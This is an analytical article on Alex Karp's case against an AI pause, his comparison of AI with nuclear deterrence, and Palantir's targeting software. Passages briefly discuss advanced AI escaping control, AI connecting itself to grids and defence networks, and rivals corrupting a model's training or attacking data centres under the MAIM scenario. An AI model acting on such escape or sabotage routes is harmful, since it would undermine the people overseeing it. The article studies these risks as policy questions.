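# Alex Karp on the US–China AI race and deterrence

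## What does Karp say about the AI race with China, and does it rule out a pause?

Alex Karp is the co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company whose software combines an organisation's scattered data so that people can search, analyse and act on it. Karp, born in 1967, earned a law degree at Stanford and a doctorate in social theory in Frankfurt, and founded Palantir in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and others. The CIA's venture capital arm invested early. Palantir now sells to armed forces, intelligence services, immigration authorities and businesses. Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $1.407 billion for the last quarter of 2025, 77% of it from the United States. Much of Palantir's AI business is running models that other firms train. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, describes Palantir as the main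 channel through which the Pentagon used Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic.

Since 2023 Karp has argued that the United States is in a race over artificial intelligence and must not lose it, and since 2025 he has usually named China as the rival. Some researchers and executives want a pause, meaning a deliberate halt in developing more advanced AI, either by one side alone or by all sides under verification. Karp replies that America's "adversaries", mainly China, Russia and Iran, would carry on. He wants "the West" to win. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* (2026), a CEOInterviews.AI transcript of a July conversation with the German publisher Mathias Döpfner, he lists its members as western Europe, America, the Five Eyes intelligence partners, Israel, Japan and Korea. When he talks about the race, he often narrows this to America alone.

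Put together from his interviews, the case runs as follows:

1. AI is dangerous.
2. Adversaries will go on building it whatever the United States does.
3. One side, the United States or China, will end up dominant.
4. Losing would be worse than the dangers of going on.

Karp therefore concludes that the United States should continue developing AI, and quickly. This is an odd argument for speed because he begins by granting that AI is dangerous, so the argument depends mostly on what other states will do and what they would gain by it.

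### The statements, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Newsio (2023), reposting a CNBC story, reported more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Karp responded on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme on 8 June, saying that only people with "no products" wanted a pause. The BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West* also quotes him giving a better reason: "It's not like if we slow down, the AI race will stop." He said other countries, especially adversaries, could not let the West keep its advantage. The remark about products was weak even then. Nine days before the broadcast, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warned that AI could lead to human extinction. They had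 not asked for a pause, but both companies had products, so a lack of products clearly did not explain their fear.

Seven weeks later Karp made the military version of the case in a New York Times essay built on a comparison with the atomic bomb. In January 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, had the largest one-day loss of market value on record. Karp told CNBC that technology "is not inherently good" and could be a threat in adversaries' hands, so America had to "run harder, run faster, have an all-country effort". He doubted the low cost estimates for DeepSeek's model, as NBC San Diego reported, but said that it had made the technology world aware of second movers, the companies that catch up by following.

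Karp made the argument most briefly on 5 June 2025, again on CNBC, when he said, "My general bias on AI is it is dangerous," and then, "either we win or China will win" (Newsio, *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*, 2025). The danger he had in mind was largely social. In *AI could unleash ‘deep societal upheavals’ that many elites are ignoring*, Ma (2025) reported his warning about work and jobs the same week.

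In November 2025, Mike Allen of Axios invited Karp to "go dark" about what could go wrong. According to Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged*, Karp said that either America or China would be the dominant player, with "very different rules depending on who wins". Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* reports that in the same answer he said America would have to "absorb a lot of risk", because AI would go right or wrong either for America or for China.

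Karp's most direct statement on a pause dates from March 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over limits on the military use of Claude. He told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew China, Russia and Iran would not build such products, but that they would, which he called a fact rather than an opinion. A stronger quotation also circulates, in which Karp says that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely", but it is poorly sourced. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article from March, took it from an X post that the article dates to May 2025. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) repeated it in Chinese in September, adding that people who want a pause are in effect asking for the adversary to win. Neither article identifies the occasion on which Karp said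 it. The Mathews interview is a more reliable source, but it concerns only legal limits on military products, which fall short of stopping research.

Palantir was blunter in its 22-point summary, published in April 2026, of a book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. On AI weapons, the company wrote that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

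Karp's emphasis had shifted by September, when he held a public conversation with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He still granted that AI was not "100 per cent good", but said that "being left behind is probably the biggest danger now". He rejected what he called the doom message and complained that a company he did not name had been spreading it every day. According to *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, he said the warnings had "elements of truth" but had frightened people and were getting in the way of adoption.

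For three years Karp has argued that others will not stop developing AI, so stopping means losing, but much of the rest of his argument has changed. In 2023 he spoke of adversaries in general and of keeping a Western lead; since 2025 he has usually named China as the rival and described it as close behind. He mocked supporters of the first call for a pause, but by 2026 he was saying that he would accept severe limits in a safer world. He used to present foreign competition as the obstacle to winning, and he now says the obstacle is partly the American public.

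### Is there one race, with one winner?

"Winning" could mean having the best model, putting AI to the widest use, or holding a military edge. Karp uses the word for all of these, sometimes in one breath. On the BBC he spoke of others winning "both on commercial areas and on the battlefield". In March 2026 he told CNBC, in Krasnova's translated account, that war and business alike are winner-take-all, and that the AI revolution is an American phenomenon down to the chips. (American firms design the leading chips, but most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan.)

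His other remarks separate the three. Fortune reported that on an earnings call in February 2026 he divided the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots" according to how far countries and institutions had rebuilt themselves around the technology. That contest could have many winners. He told Lutnick that America had an enormous advantage in producing AI, but that Japan, South Korea and China might find it politically easier to get people to use it. If he is right, one country could lead in building models and another in using them, so "either we win or China will win" has no single answer. According to CEOInterviews.AI's summary of the July interview, Karp thinks politics will settle the contest between the two countries more than technology will.

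The lead in models can at least be measured. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on public sale by about three months. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

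Both figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with America, and Epoch AI's figure covers open-weight models from any country. Raschka used benchmark scores, and a model can score well on benchmarks but do worse in daily use. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the best existing models may be larger than the gap between released ones. Neither figure measures how well an army uses the models it has. Still, a lead of three to seven months is short by the standards of military procurement, and it doesn't fit easily with the idea that the race has a finishing line.

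Around its August 2025 results, Palantir made a similar point, warning that "it's not a given that we win just because we're ahead" and that being far ahead was "often a danger zone" (Fortune, 2025). This was a plea for effort, but taken literally it also means that leads can be lost, so a country that trails one year may catch up the next.

A serious counterargument is that if AI systems take over more of AI research, the country with the best system will improve fastest, and a lead of a few months could widen until nobody can close it. The race would then have one winner, and a short lead at the right moment would matter a great deal. Karp's third premise depends on something like this being true, but his interviews give it little support, because he talks mostly about usefulness, adoption and targeting, where countries that are behind can copy the leader.

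In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, disputes a story popular among American technology leaders and officials, in which the US and China are racing to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a decisive advantage. He argues that there was little evidence of China running such a race when Americans began to speak of one. He also argues that this talk is harmful because it gives companies a reason to resist regulation, makes cooperation look naive, and may persuade China to start such a race.

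The best reply is that a state can be in a race without declaring one. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek's founder has said the company's aim is general intelligence. Planners in Washington also have to consider what China could do as well as what it says, because intentions can change in a year, while chip plants and research teams take much longer to build. This reply establishes that the two countries are rivals, which is enough to support Karp's claim that adversaries will keep building, but it doesn't show that the race will have a single winner. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique applies only partly to Karp, who describes a race that is less about superintelligence than about factories and armies, and that was well under way before any machine came near general intelligence.

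### Would losing cost Americans their rights?

The premise that losing the race is worse than continuing it rests heavily on a claim about liberty. When Axios asked him about the risks to people, Karp said that there were "huge dangers" in surveillance, but that "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Gizmodo took this as a preference for a surveillance state over a Chinese victory, and pointed out that Karp profits from the path he recommends. His words were narrower than that headline, because he ranked surveillance as the lesser of two dangers and did not welcome either.

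Karp's ranking still doesn't explain how a Chinese lead in AI would cost Americans their rights. It could happen through military coercion, or through Chinese companies and officials setting the terms for everyone's use of the technology. Karp's phrase "very different rules" suggests the second, but leaves unclear how such rules would apply to people in the United States. Domestic surveillance is a more direct threat because the US government already has jurisdiction over Americans and the software to monitor them.

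Karp has since softened this position, or at least limited it. In March 2026 he told CNBC that there were "lots of reasons" to restrict AI in domestic law enforcement, because tools this powerful could gut constitutional rights even when used lawfully (Schisgall 2026, *Palantir CEO*). He told Mathews that Silicon Valley should form a consortium and impose limits on itself at home, while the military should have "wide license" abroad. Civil liberties groups are skeptical of this coming from Palantir, which they accuse of helping the government watch people, and they cite its work for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Karp denies the charge and says the product protects privacy. Whoever is right about the company, his March position weakens the trade-off he offered in November, because if America can restrict its police and still compete with China, fear of China is no reason to accept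 surveillance at home.

### From a race to no pause

Even if everything Karp says about rivalry is true, whether a pause is foolish depends on what kind of pause it is. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. The table shows the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same table.

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
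|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and each gets 1, though each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to the situation Karp described on the BBC.

But the payoff of 4 for racing alone includes only the prize. Karp's first premise is that AI is dangerous, and the winner has to live with that danger too. If the danger subtracts 2, racing alone yields 2. A state that expects the other to pause then does better by pausing too (3 against 2), so a mutual pause becomes stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because pausing while the other races still yields 0, against 1 for racing. Each state's best choice therefore depends on what it expects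 the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the other state pauses, pausing yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better only when *p* is above one half.

Inspection can help even if the payoff for undetected cheating stays at the original 4. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other state to start racing again, so that both end with 1. The average payoff for cheating is then *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 for keeping the bargain when *q* is above one third. On these numbers, inspectors could miss almost two thirds of cheats and each state would still do better by keeping the bargain.

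A pause by one side alone does badly in both versions of the game, which supports Karp. It would make sense only if a race between two states were so dangerous that it left them worse off than giving up, which would mean changing the 1 in the table to a number below 0. People who expect advanced AI to escape control and kill everyone do believe this, since it would then hardly matter who had built it. Karp does not, and his argument depends partly on his dismissal of the doom message in September. Real states also differ from the players in the table, because one may be ahead of the other. The leader may like a pause that freezes its lead, and the follower may refuse one for the same reason, although this matters less to both if the gap is only a few months.

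The 2023 open letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and would "include all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree to one quickly. The letter was addressed to laboratories and did not explain how anyone would check a Chinese one, which is a real gap. But Karp's answer on the BBC, that the race would not stop "if we slow down", is an objection to a pause by one side, which the letter did not propose.

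It is unclear whether Karp would accept a joint pause. In October 2023 he said that he would not have invited China to the British government's AI summit because the world was in an arms race and fracturing, as Benzinga's *Palantir CEO, Alex Karp, Criticizes UK's Decision to Invite China* reported. Excluding China from such meetings would make a verified pause hard to agree. Yet the condition he gave Mathews was "if we knew" that the adversaries would not build, and verification is meant to provide that knowledge. The disagreement is then about whether inspectors could verify compliance. Training the largest models takes many chips and, as Karp stressed to Lutnick, a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. Better algorithms, smaller models and military uses of existing models are much easier to conceal. A treaty might therefore limit the largest training runs but do little about the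 weapons software that Karp most wants America to have.

Anthropic has begun a limited, one-sided pause, which does not bind its competitors in China or California. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model act as its makers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Six weeks is about half of the three-month lead that Raschka measured, but the American lead would shrink by that much only if every other American laboratory also stopped. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities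 by a median of two to three days.

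## Does the comparison with nuclear deterrence hold?

Karp's case against a pause gives Americans a reason to build military AI, but no reason to expect that building it will make war less likely. To argue that it will, he compares AI with nuclear weapons. He thinks fear of the bomb, together with American military power, has kept the great powers from fighting one another since 1945, and that AI weapons can replace the bomb as a deterrent.

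### The 2023 essay

"Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons" (Karp, 2023), published in The New York Times on 25 July 2023, begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Karp quotes Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you build it and argue about its use afterwards, and his statement after Hiroshima and Nagasaki that physicists "have known sin". Karp writes that computer science has reached a similar crossroads, where society can rein in or even halt the most advanced AI, or allow "more unfettered experimentation" with a technology that may shape this century's politics as nuclear arms shaped the last one's.

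Karp writes that even the people who build large language models do not clearly understand why they work, cites an essay in Time magazine predicting that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth, and calls such concerns "not unjustified". His own, narrower concern is that software can help deploy lethal weapons and that combining weapons with increasingly autonomous AI brings risks. He never answers the prediction about extinction. He writes that a halt would be "misguided", and he suspects some of its supporters of distrusting the public.

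Karp then asks for engineering and regulation that would put "moats and guardrails" around the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to electrical grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. Summaries of the essay often leave this out. The proposal is sensible as far as it goes, since a model that cannot reach a power grid cannot shut it down, but it does not limit how capable AI becomes. It is also slightly at odds with the rest of the essay, because military AI is useful mainly when it has access to defence networks, and Palantir sells software that provides that access. The proposal is consistent with the rest of the essay only if people, not the AI, make each connection, and Karp does not explain who would check this. The proposal has since received little attention. DW's *Palantir* (2026), the German broadcaster's summary of the 22 points, lists nothing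 like it.

After discussing guardrails, Karp argues that adversaries "will proceed" whatever Americans decide, and that building weapons can help keep the peace. He takes the second idea from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, and who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". On this view, a state can negotiate from strength if it has the tools to use force and credibly threatens to use them. Karp therefore argues that engineers who refuse military work, as employees at Google and Microsoft did, weaken the country that made their fortunes possible. Karp acknowledges that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and says that its interests and America's are aligned.

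The essay closes with the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939, urging him to look into an atomic bomb. Karp wants equally swift action now, but the precedent supports him less than he suggests. Einstein and Leo Szilard, who worked on the letter with him, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. After the war it emerged that German physicists had not come close to building one, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known. Nobody could have known in 1939, which is a point in Karp's favour, but his example is still a race in which one side was barely competing. The United States also first used the bomb to end a war, and only later as a deterrent.

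### From winning battles to preventing wars

Karp's earliest version of the comparison was about fighting. In December 2022 he emailed David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist who was reporting on Palantir's work in Ukraine. Ignatius's *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine* quotes Karp as saying that the power of algorithmic warfare now "equates to having tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller ones meant for use against armies in the field. Russia had them in that war and Ukraine did not. Ignatius, not Karp, drew the lesson about deterrence, writing that China should think twice about attacking Taiwan.

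In an August 2024 interview with the New York Times, which Fortune reported, Karp said that a nuclear deterrent was "actually less effective" because the West was very unlikely to use such a weapon, "whereas our adversaries might". He called this "technological parity but moral disparity" and concluded that the Pentagon should develop autonomous weapons at full speed. He also said the president should tell adversaries which lines they must not cross and then enforce them.

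In *The Technological Republic*, published in February 2025, Karp and Zamiska write that "the atomic age is now coming to a close" and that software will be the deterrent of this century, as the bomb was of the last. They use the comparison to call for a new Manhattan Project, named after the wartime programme that built the bomb, and complain that the Pentagon had asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2% of its proposed budget of $886 billion. According to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a project by that name in November 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, made a similar call in July 2025.

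The 22 points of April 2026 repeat the claim without the argument for it. In point 12, Palantir (2026) says that nuclear deterrence is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." will replace it.

### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. PolicyEd's *Deterrence*, an introduction for general readers, lists three ingredients: the capability to act, credibility, and clear communication about what the defender will and will not accept. *Deterrence* (2025), from the think tank Defense Priorities, adds that a threat works only with an implicit assurance that the adversary will not suffer if it holds back.

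A line of algebra shows how these fit together. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G* if its attack succeeds, with probability *s*, and to suffer a cost *C* if the defender carries out its threat, with probability *p*. Let *V* be what the attacker expects to have if it does nothing. Deterrence holds when

*sG* − *pC* < *V*

These are all the attacker's own estimates, so communication matters. A defender can lower *s* by making the attack likely to fail, which strategists call denial, or raise *C* by threatening punishment. The credibility of that threat is *p*. Assurance keeps *V* high, because a state that expects to suffer even if it holds back has little reason not to attack.

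In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes hurting an enemy from seizing or defending something by force, and argues that hurting is useful only for changing someone's behaviour. Targeting software works mostly by denial, since it helps an army find and destroy attacking forces. Karp's best-known quotation, about the "power to hurt", therefore suits bombs aimed at cities better than it suits most of what Palantir sells. AI could also be used to hurt, though, for instance through cyberattacks on infrastructure.

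Karp also quotes Schelling's remark that violence must be "anticipated" but omits the next sentence, which is about *V*: "And it has to be avoidable by accommodation." An adapted extract from the book in Semafor omits it too, though it adds Schelling's view that war is "always a bargaining process". Karp's 2024 advice to name the lines and enforce them implies that an adversary who stays behind them is safe, but he says much more about frightening adversaries than about reassuring them.

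### Can an enemy see a software advantage?

After August 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. Karp concedes at the end of his essay that AI's capabilities are "far less visible" than the bomb's. Displaying them can also make them useless. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that defenders can counter a cyber weapon if a state reveals too much about it. The same paper calls this problem somewhat overstated, because governments already take account of rival hacking teams without knowing their exact tools. A reputation can deter even when the details stay secret. For AI deterrence in general, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends publishing red lines while concealing response options and intelligence sources.

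Battlefield software has an advantage as a deterrent because other armies can see its results. Karp told Ignatius that the public underestimated algorithmic warfare but that "our adversaries no longer do". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) agrees that Ukraine is proving these systems in combat, but describes a community of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that trades battlefield lessons and develops systems together. Each demonstration therefore also teaches the adversaries it is meant to deter. The results also come from fighting one particular army, so a Chinese planner still has to guess how the software would perform over Taiwan after both sides have rewritten theirs. That uncertainty might make a cautious leader more cautious, but an ambitious one can believe what suits him. Nuclear weapons left less room for that mistake, since even a low estimate of the enemy's arsenal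 meant destroyed cities.

### Mutual vulnerability or superiority?

Nuclear deterrence has had two different forms. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the bomb. Once the Soviet Union had built up its own arsenal, stability depended on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Neither side could win by striking first, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

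Karp wants American superiority. The 2023 essay calls for "technical superiority" and for an advantage that will constrain adversaries over the long term, and the book goes further. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, quotes its call for a Manhattan Project to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield". Yet most of the long peace that Karp praises came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. During the monopoly, Stalin blockaded West Berlin and communists took power in Czechoslovakia, although the Soviet Union did not invade western Europe. Karp and Zamiska credit the peace to American supremacy as a whole more than to the bomb alone, but a history of mutual vulnerability is weak evidence for the benefits of superiority.

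A bid for superiority can also provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent, which is the main argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, so none of them is hostile to technology. They argue that a state close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost all mental work, would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would try to stop it. The rivals might start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a model's training, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured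 destruction of the Cold War. On this view, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in the American desert would be easy to see from space and easy to hit.

Karp has a good answer to this comparison, because he is not asking for the monopoly on superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise. They support AI-enabled weapons and a strong domestic drone industry, so much of what Palantir does would fit their plan. The difficulty is "exclusive control", because the most sophisticated battlefield AI may run on the same models and chips as the projects they consider destabilising. A rival looking at a secret national programme could not easily tell which it was. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspection and transparency so that states can distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, but a new Manhattan Project would offer neither if it resembled the original.

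*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the threat restrains governments only if they already believe in it, and that better security might leave missiles as the only way to carry out the threat. AI also keeps improving, so any balance may be temporary. They do not reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear escalation and they cannot tell which is riskier. Since the paper appeared, American laboratories have kept training stronger models, which suggests that fear of sabotage has not held them back much so far.

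A monopolist could also promise restraint. Karp's supporters can fairly point out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949. But a rival has to believe the promise before it knows how the monopolist will behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how Washington might persuade others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and warns that adversaries who are not persuaded may consider preventive war. Its suggestions include diplomacy, rules on who may use the systems and for what, and hardware that prevents an AI from having certain capabilities. Karp has proposed nothing comparable for relations with China.

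AI could also disturb the nuclear balance directly, by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that a second strike depends on. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, thinks this is less likely to be decisive than people fear, because AI will also help hide these forces with decoys, false signals and underwater drones that imitate submarines. He expects AI to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without erasing it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) puts more emphasis on timing. Construction of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up research enough, an adversary might find a weakness much faster than a navy can replace its submarines.

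### Can America keep the lead?

The Soviet Union needed four years, good spies and an enormous industrial effort to end the American nuclear monopoly. Software is easier to copy, and the measured gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight model is now a matter of months. Hartung, who studies the arms industry, calls exclusive control a dream. He compares it with the belief after 1945 that America could stay permanently ahead in nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have. He also compares it with later promises of victory through technology, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's missile shield. In his account, the technology failed, enemies found cheap countermeasures, or morale and local knowledge decided the war.

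This is a good argument that no lead will be permanent, but a weaker one against seeking a lead. Fighter aircraft and radar gave no country a permanent lead either, and no one concludes that an air force should do without them. Rehman also gives a reason why a lead in using a technology might outlast a lead in inventing it. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than who invented them. An enemy who steals a model would still need officers who trust it, units that share data and programmers near the front. Ignatius reported in 2022 that Russia had tried to build its own electronic battlefield tools with little success, largely because its units had trouble sharing information.

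America may be able to keep a lead in military software by renewing it constantly, which is close to what Karp says about effort. But that lead would be a strange replacement for nuclear weapons, because a missile submarine can deter for decades with much the same missiles, while a software lead has to be won again every few months and both sides may misjudge who is ahead. Karp has been inconsistent about whether America is ahead. In 2024 he said that "we have parity technologically", but in his book six months later he wanted to "retain" exclusive control, which assumes that America already had it.

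### Are usable weapons more credible?

Karp's argument is strongest here. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that some threats are persuasive by themselves and others "are bound to look like bluffs". A threat to destroy Moscow over a cut undersea cable would look like a bluff. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel was widely believed to have them.

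In an invented example, an attack is certain to succeed and worth 10 to the attacker, and *V* is 0. A nuclear reply that would inflict a loss of 1,000 deters the attack if the attacker puts the reply's probability above 1%. For a minor attack on a distant ally, the attacker may put it at 0.1%, so the expected loss is only 1 and deterrence fails. A drone reply that would inflict a loss of 20, but that the attacker considers 90% likely, has an expected loss of 18 and deters. If the drones also cut the attack's chance of success to 30%, its expected gain falls to 3, and the drones deter if the attacker puts the chance of the reply above 15%. Much of the deterrence in this last case comes from denial, which military software is good at.

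But the argument is about limited attacks, so it doesn't show that the atomic age is ending. Karp's premise in 2024 was that adversaries might use nuclear weapons when the West would not. If he is right, an army that is losing to drones could turn to its nuclear weapons, and no number of drones would replace the threat of retaliation in kind. The West would then need its nuclear weapons more than before, along with weapons it is more willing to use. Threats to use those other weapons are more credible partly because using them is less terrible, but that may also weaken restraint. Defense Priorities credits nuclear weapons with making leaders unusually cautious about any step that could escalate, and Hartung argues that weapons which spare a country's own soldiers may make war more tempting.

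Rehman suggests that American officials tone down sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen a nuclear competition with both China and Russia that the United States may no longer be able to dominate. Karp is not an official, but his company supplies the Pentagon, and Chinese planners could reasonably take notice when it announces the end of the atomic age.

### Protection or dependence for allies

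During the Cold War, many of America's allies relied on its promise to risk its own cities for theirs. Defense Priorities notes that this promise has always strained credibility. Usable weapons could ease this problem, because an ally with good software and plenty of drones could stop an invasion without asking an American president to start a nuclear war. The 22 points also call for undoing the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan. *Deep dive*, International Intrigue's newsletter commentary on the points, observes that Germany's neighbours are urging it to rearm and that Japan's seem increasingly open to Japan doing the same.

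The objection is that the software would belong to someone else. Ignatius, who admired what he saw in Kyiv, asked in 2022 how far countries should depend on entrepreneurs whose political views could change. In *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Carneiro raises the problem of states "without algorithmic independence". The former British minister Rory Stewart accepts the defence that Palantir merely improves the plumbing of government, and worries about it for that reason. According to Smith's *The philosopher king of Palantir*, he thinks recent strains between London and Washington show the danger of relying on American suppliers who could cut off the service. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted by DW, wants Europe to divest from Palantir altogether, mainly because of its politics.

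Spagnuolo (2026) takes the worry furthest in *The Palantir Manifesto and the New Grammar of Hybrid Warfare*, written for the NATO Defense College Foundation. The paper describes a "privatization of deterrence" in which power passes from ministries and parliaments to the boards of technology companies, because whoever owns the code decides what commanders can see. The argument holds only if armed forces rely exclusively on proprietary software, and none does. Governments can also write contracts, demand copies of the code and, in an emergency, requisition a company's assets. But those powers help the United States more than they help allies such as Portugal, which cannot requisition a company in another country.

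Dependence on America is not new either. Britain's nuclear missiles come from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons. Palantir offered a partial answer to such dependence in July 2026, in a nine-point post urging institutions to own their data and their models' weights. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, remarks that the principle "neatly sells Palantir". Owning both would protect an ally against a model company that changed its terms or withdrew its service. It would offer less protection against the supplier of the platform that connects the model to satellites, commanders and guns, because an army that rents that platform needs the supplier's cooperation for as long as the war lasts.

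## What is software-defined warfare, and what has it achieved?

Software-defined warfare is the view that military advantage comes mainly from constantly updated software that links sensors, data, commanders and weapons. Missiles and shells still do the damage, but on this view the army that finds targets and learns from its mistakes fastest can beat one with more weapons. Karp's claims about deterrence depend on this view being true, because software will deter an enemy only if it helps to win battles.

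### From sensor to strike

The best-known example is Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting and battle-management system. It began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone video, where people watching all day still missed things. Google worked on it but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, then took his idea for a clickable battlefield map to Palantir, as the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson recounts in a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). Palantir built the present system under a contract that Air Force Times puts at $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

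Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle that was not there the day before. Maven, which draws on about 179 data feeds by the latest public count, puts the picture on a shared map with radar signals, drone video and intercepted communications. Image-recognition software marks the vehicle as a possible missile launcher. A person reviews the evidence and decides whether the vehicle is a lawful target worth hitting. If so, the software suggests which unit is best placed to strike and with what weapon, and a commander chooses. Damage reports then go back into the system, which can produce a new list of targets. Commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" to do this, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

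Language models were a late addition. Claude, introduced in 2024, reads and summarises documents and helps staff sort and rank targets, but it does not find vehicles in photographs.

Karp says people stay in charge, and in May 2026 he told UNITED24 Media, for *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, that they must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". But being able to stop a strike is a weaker safeguard than having to approve it, because a strike that needs no approval goes ahead if the person is too tired or busy to stop it. Pentagon policy asks for "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force. Manson calls this wording vague and reads it as asking people to supervise more than decide. There is also pressure to loosen the policy. In an essay for Common Dreams, Hartung quotes Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under Joe Biden: "If you have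 a human in the loop, you will lose."

### What Karp asked the Senate for

On 6 December 2023 Karp submitted his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* to a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer organised to prepare AI legislation. Karp (2023) called AI-enabled software America's "number one advantage" over its near-peer competitors. But "AI alone decays rapidly," he wrote, and it works only on top of well-managed data, connected systems and security rules. Palantir sells these things, but Manson's account independently supports the point. When American officers began looking for Russian tanks in Ukraine in 2022, Manson says, their algorithms had not learned to cope with snow or tanks, so the team had to gather new images and have the algorithms retrained overnight.

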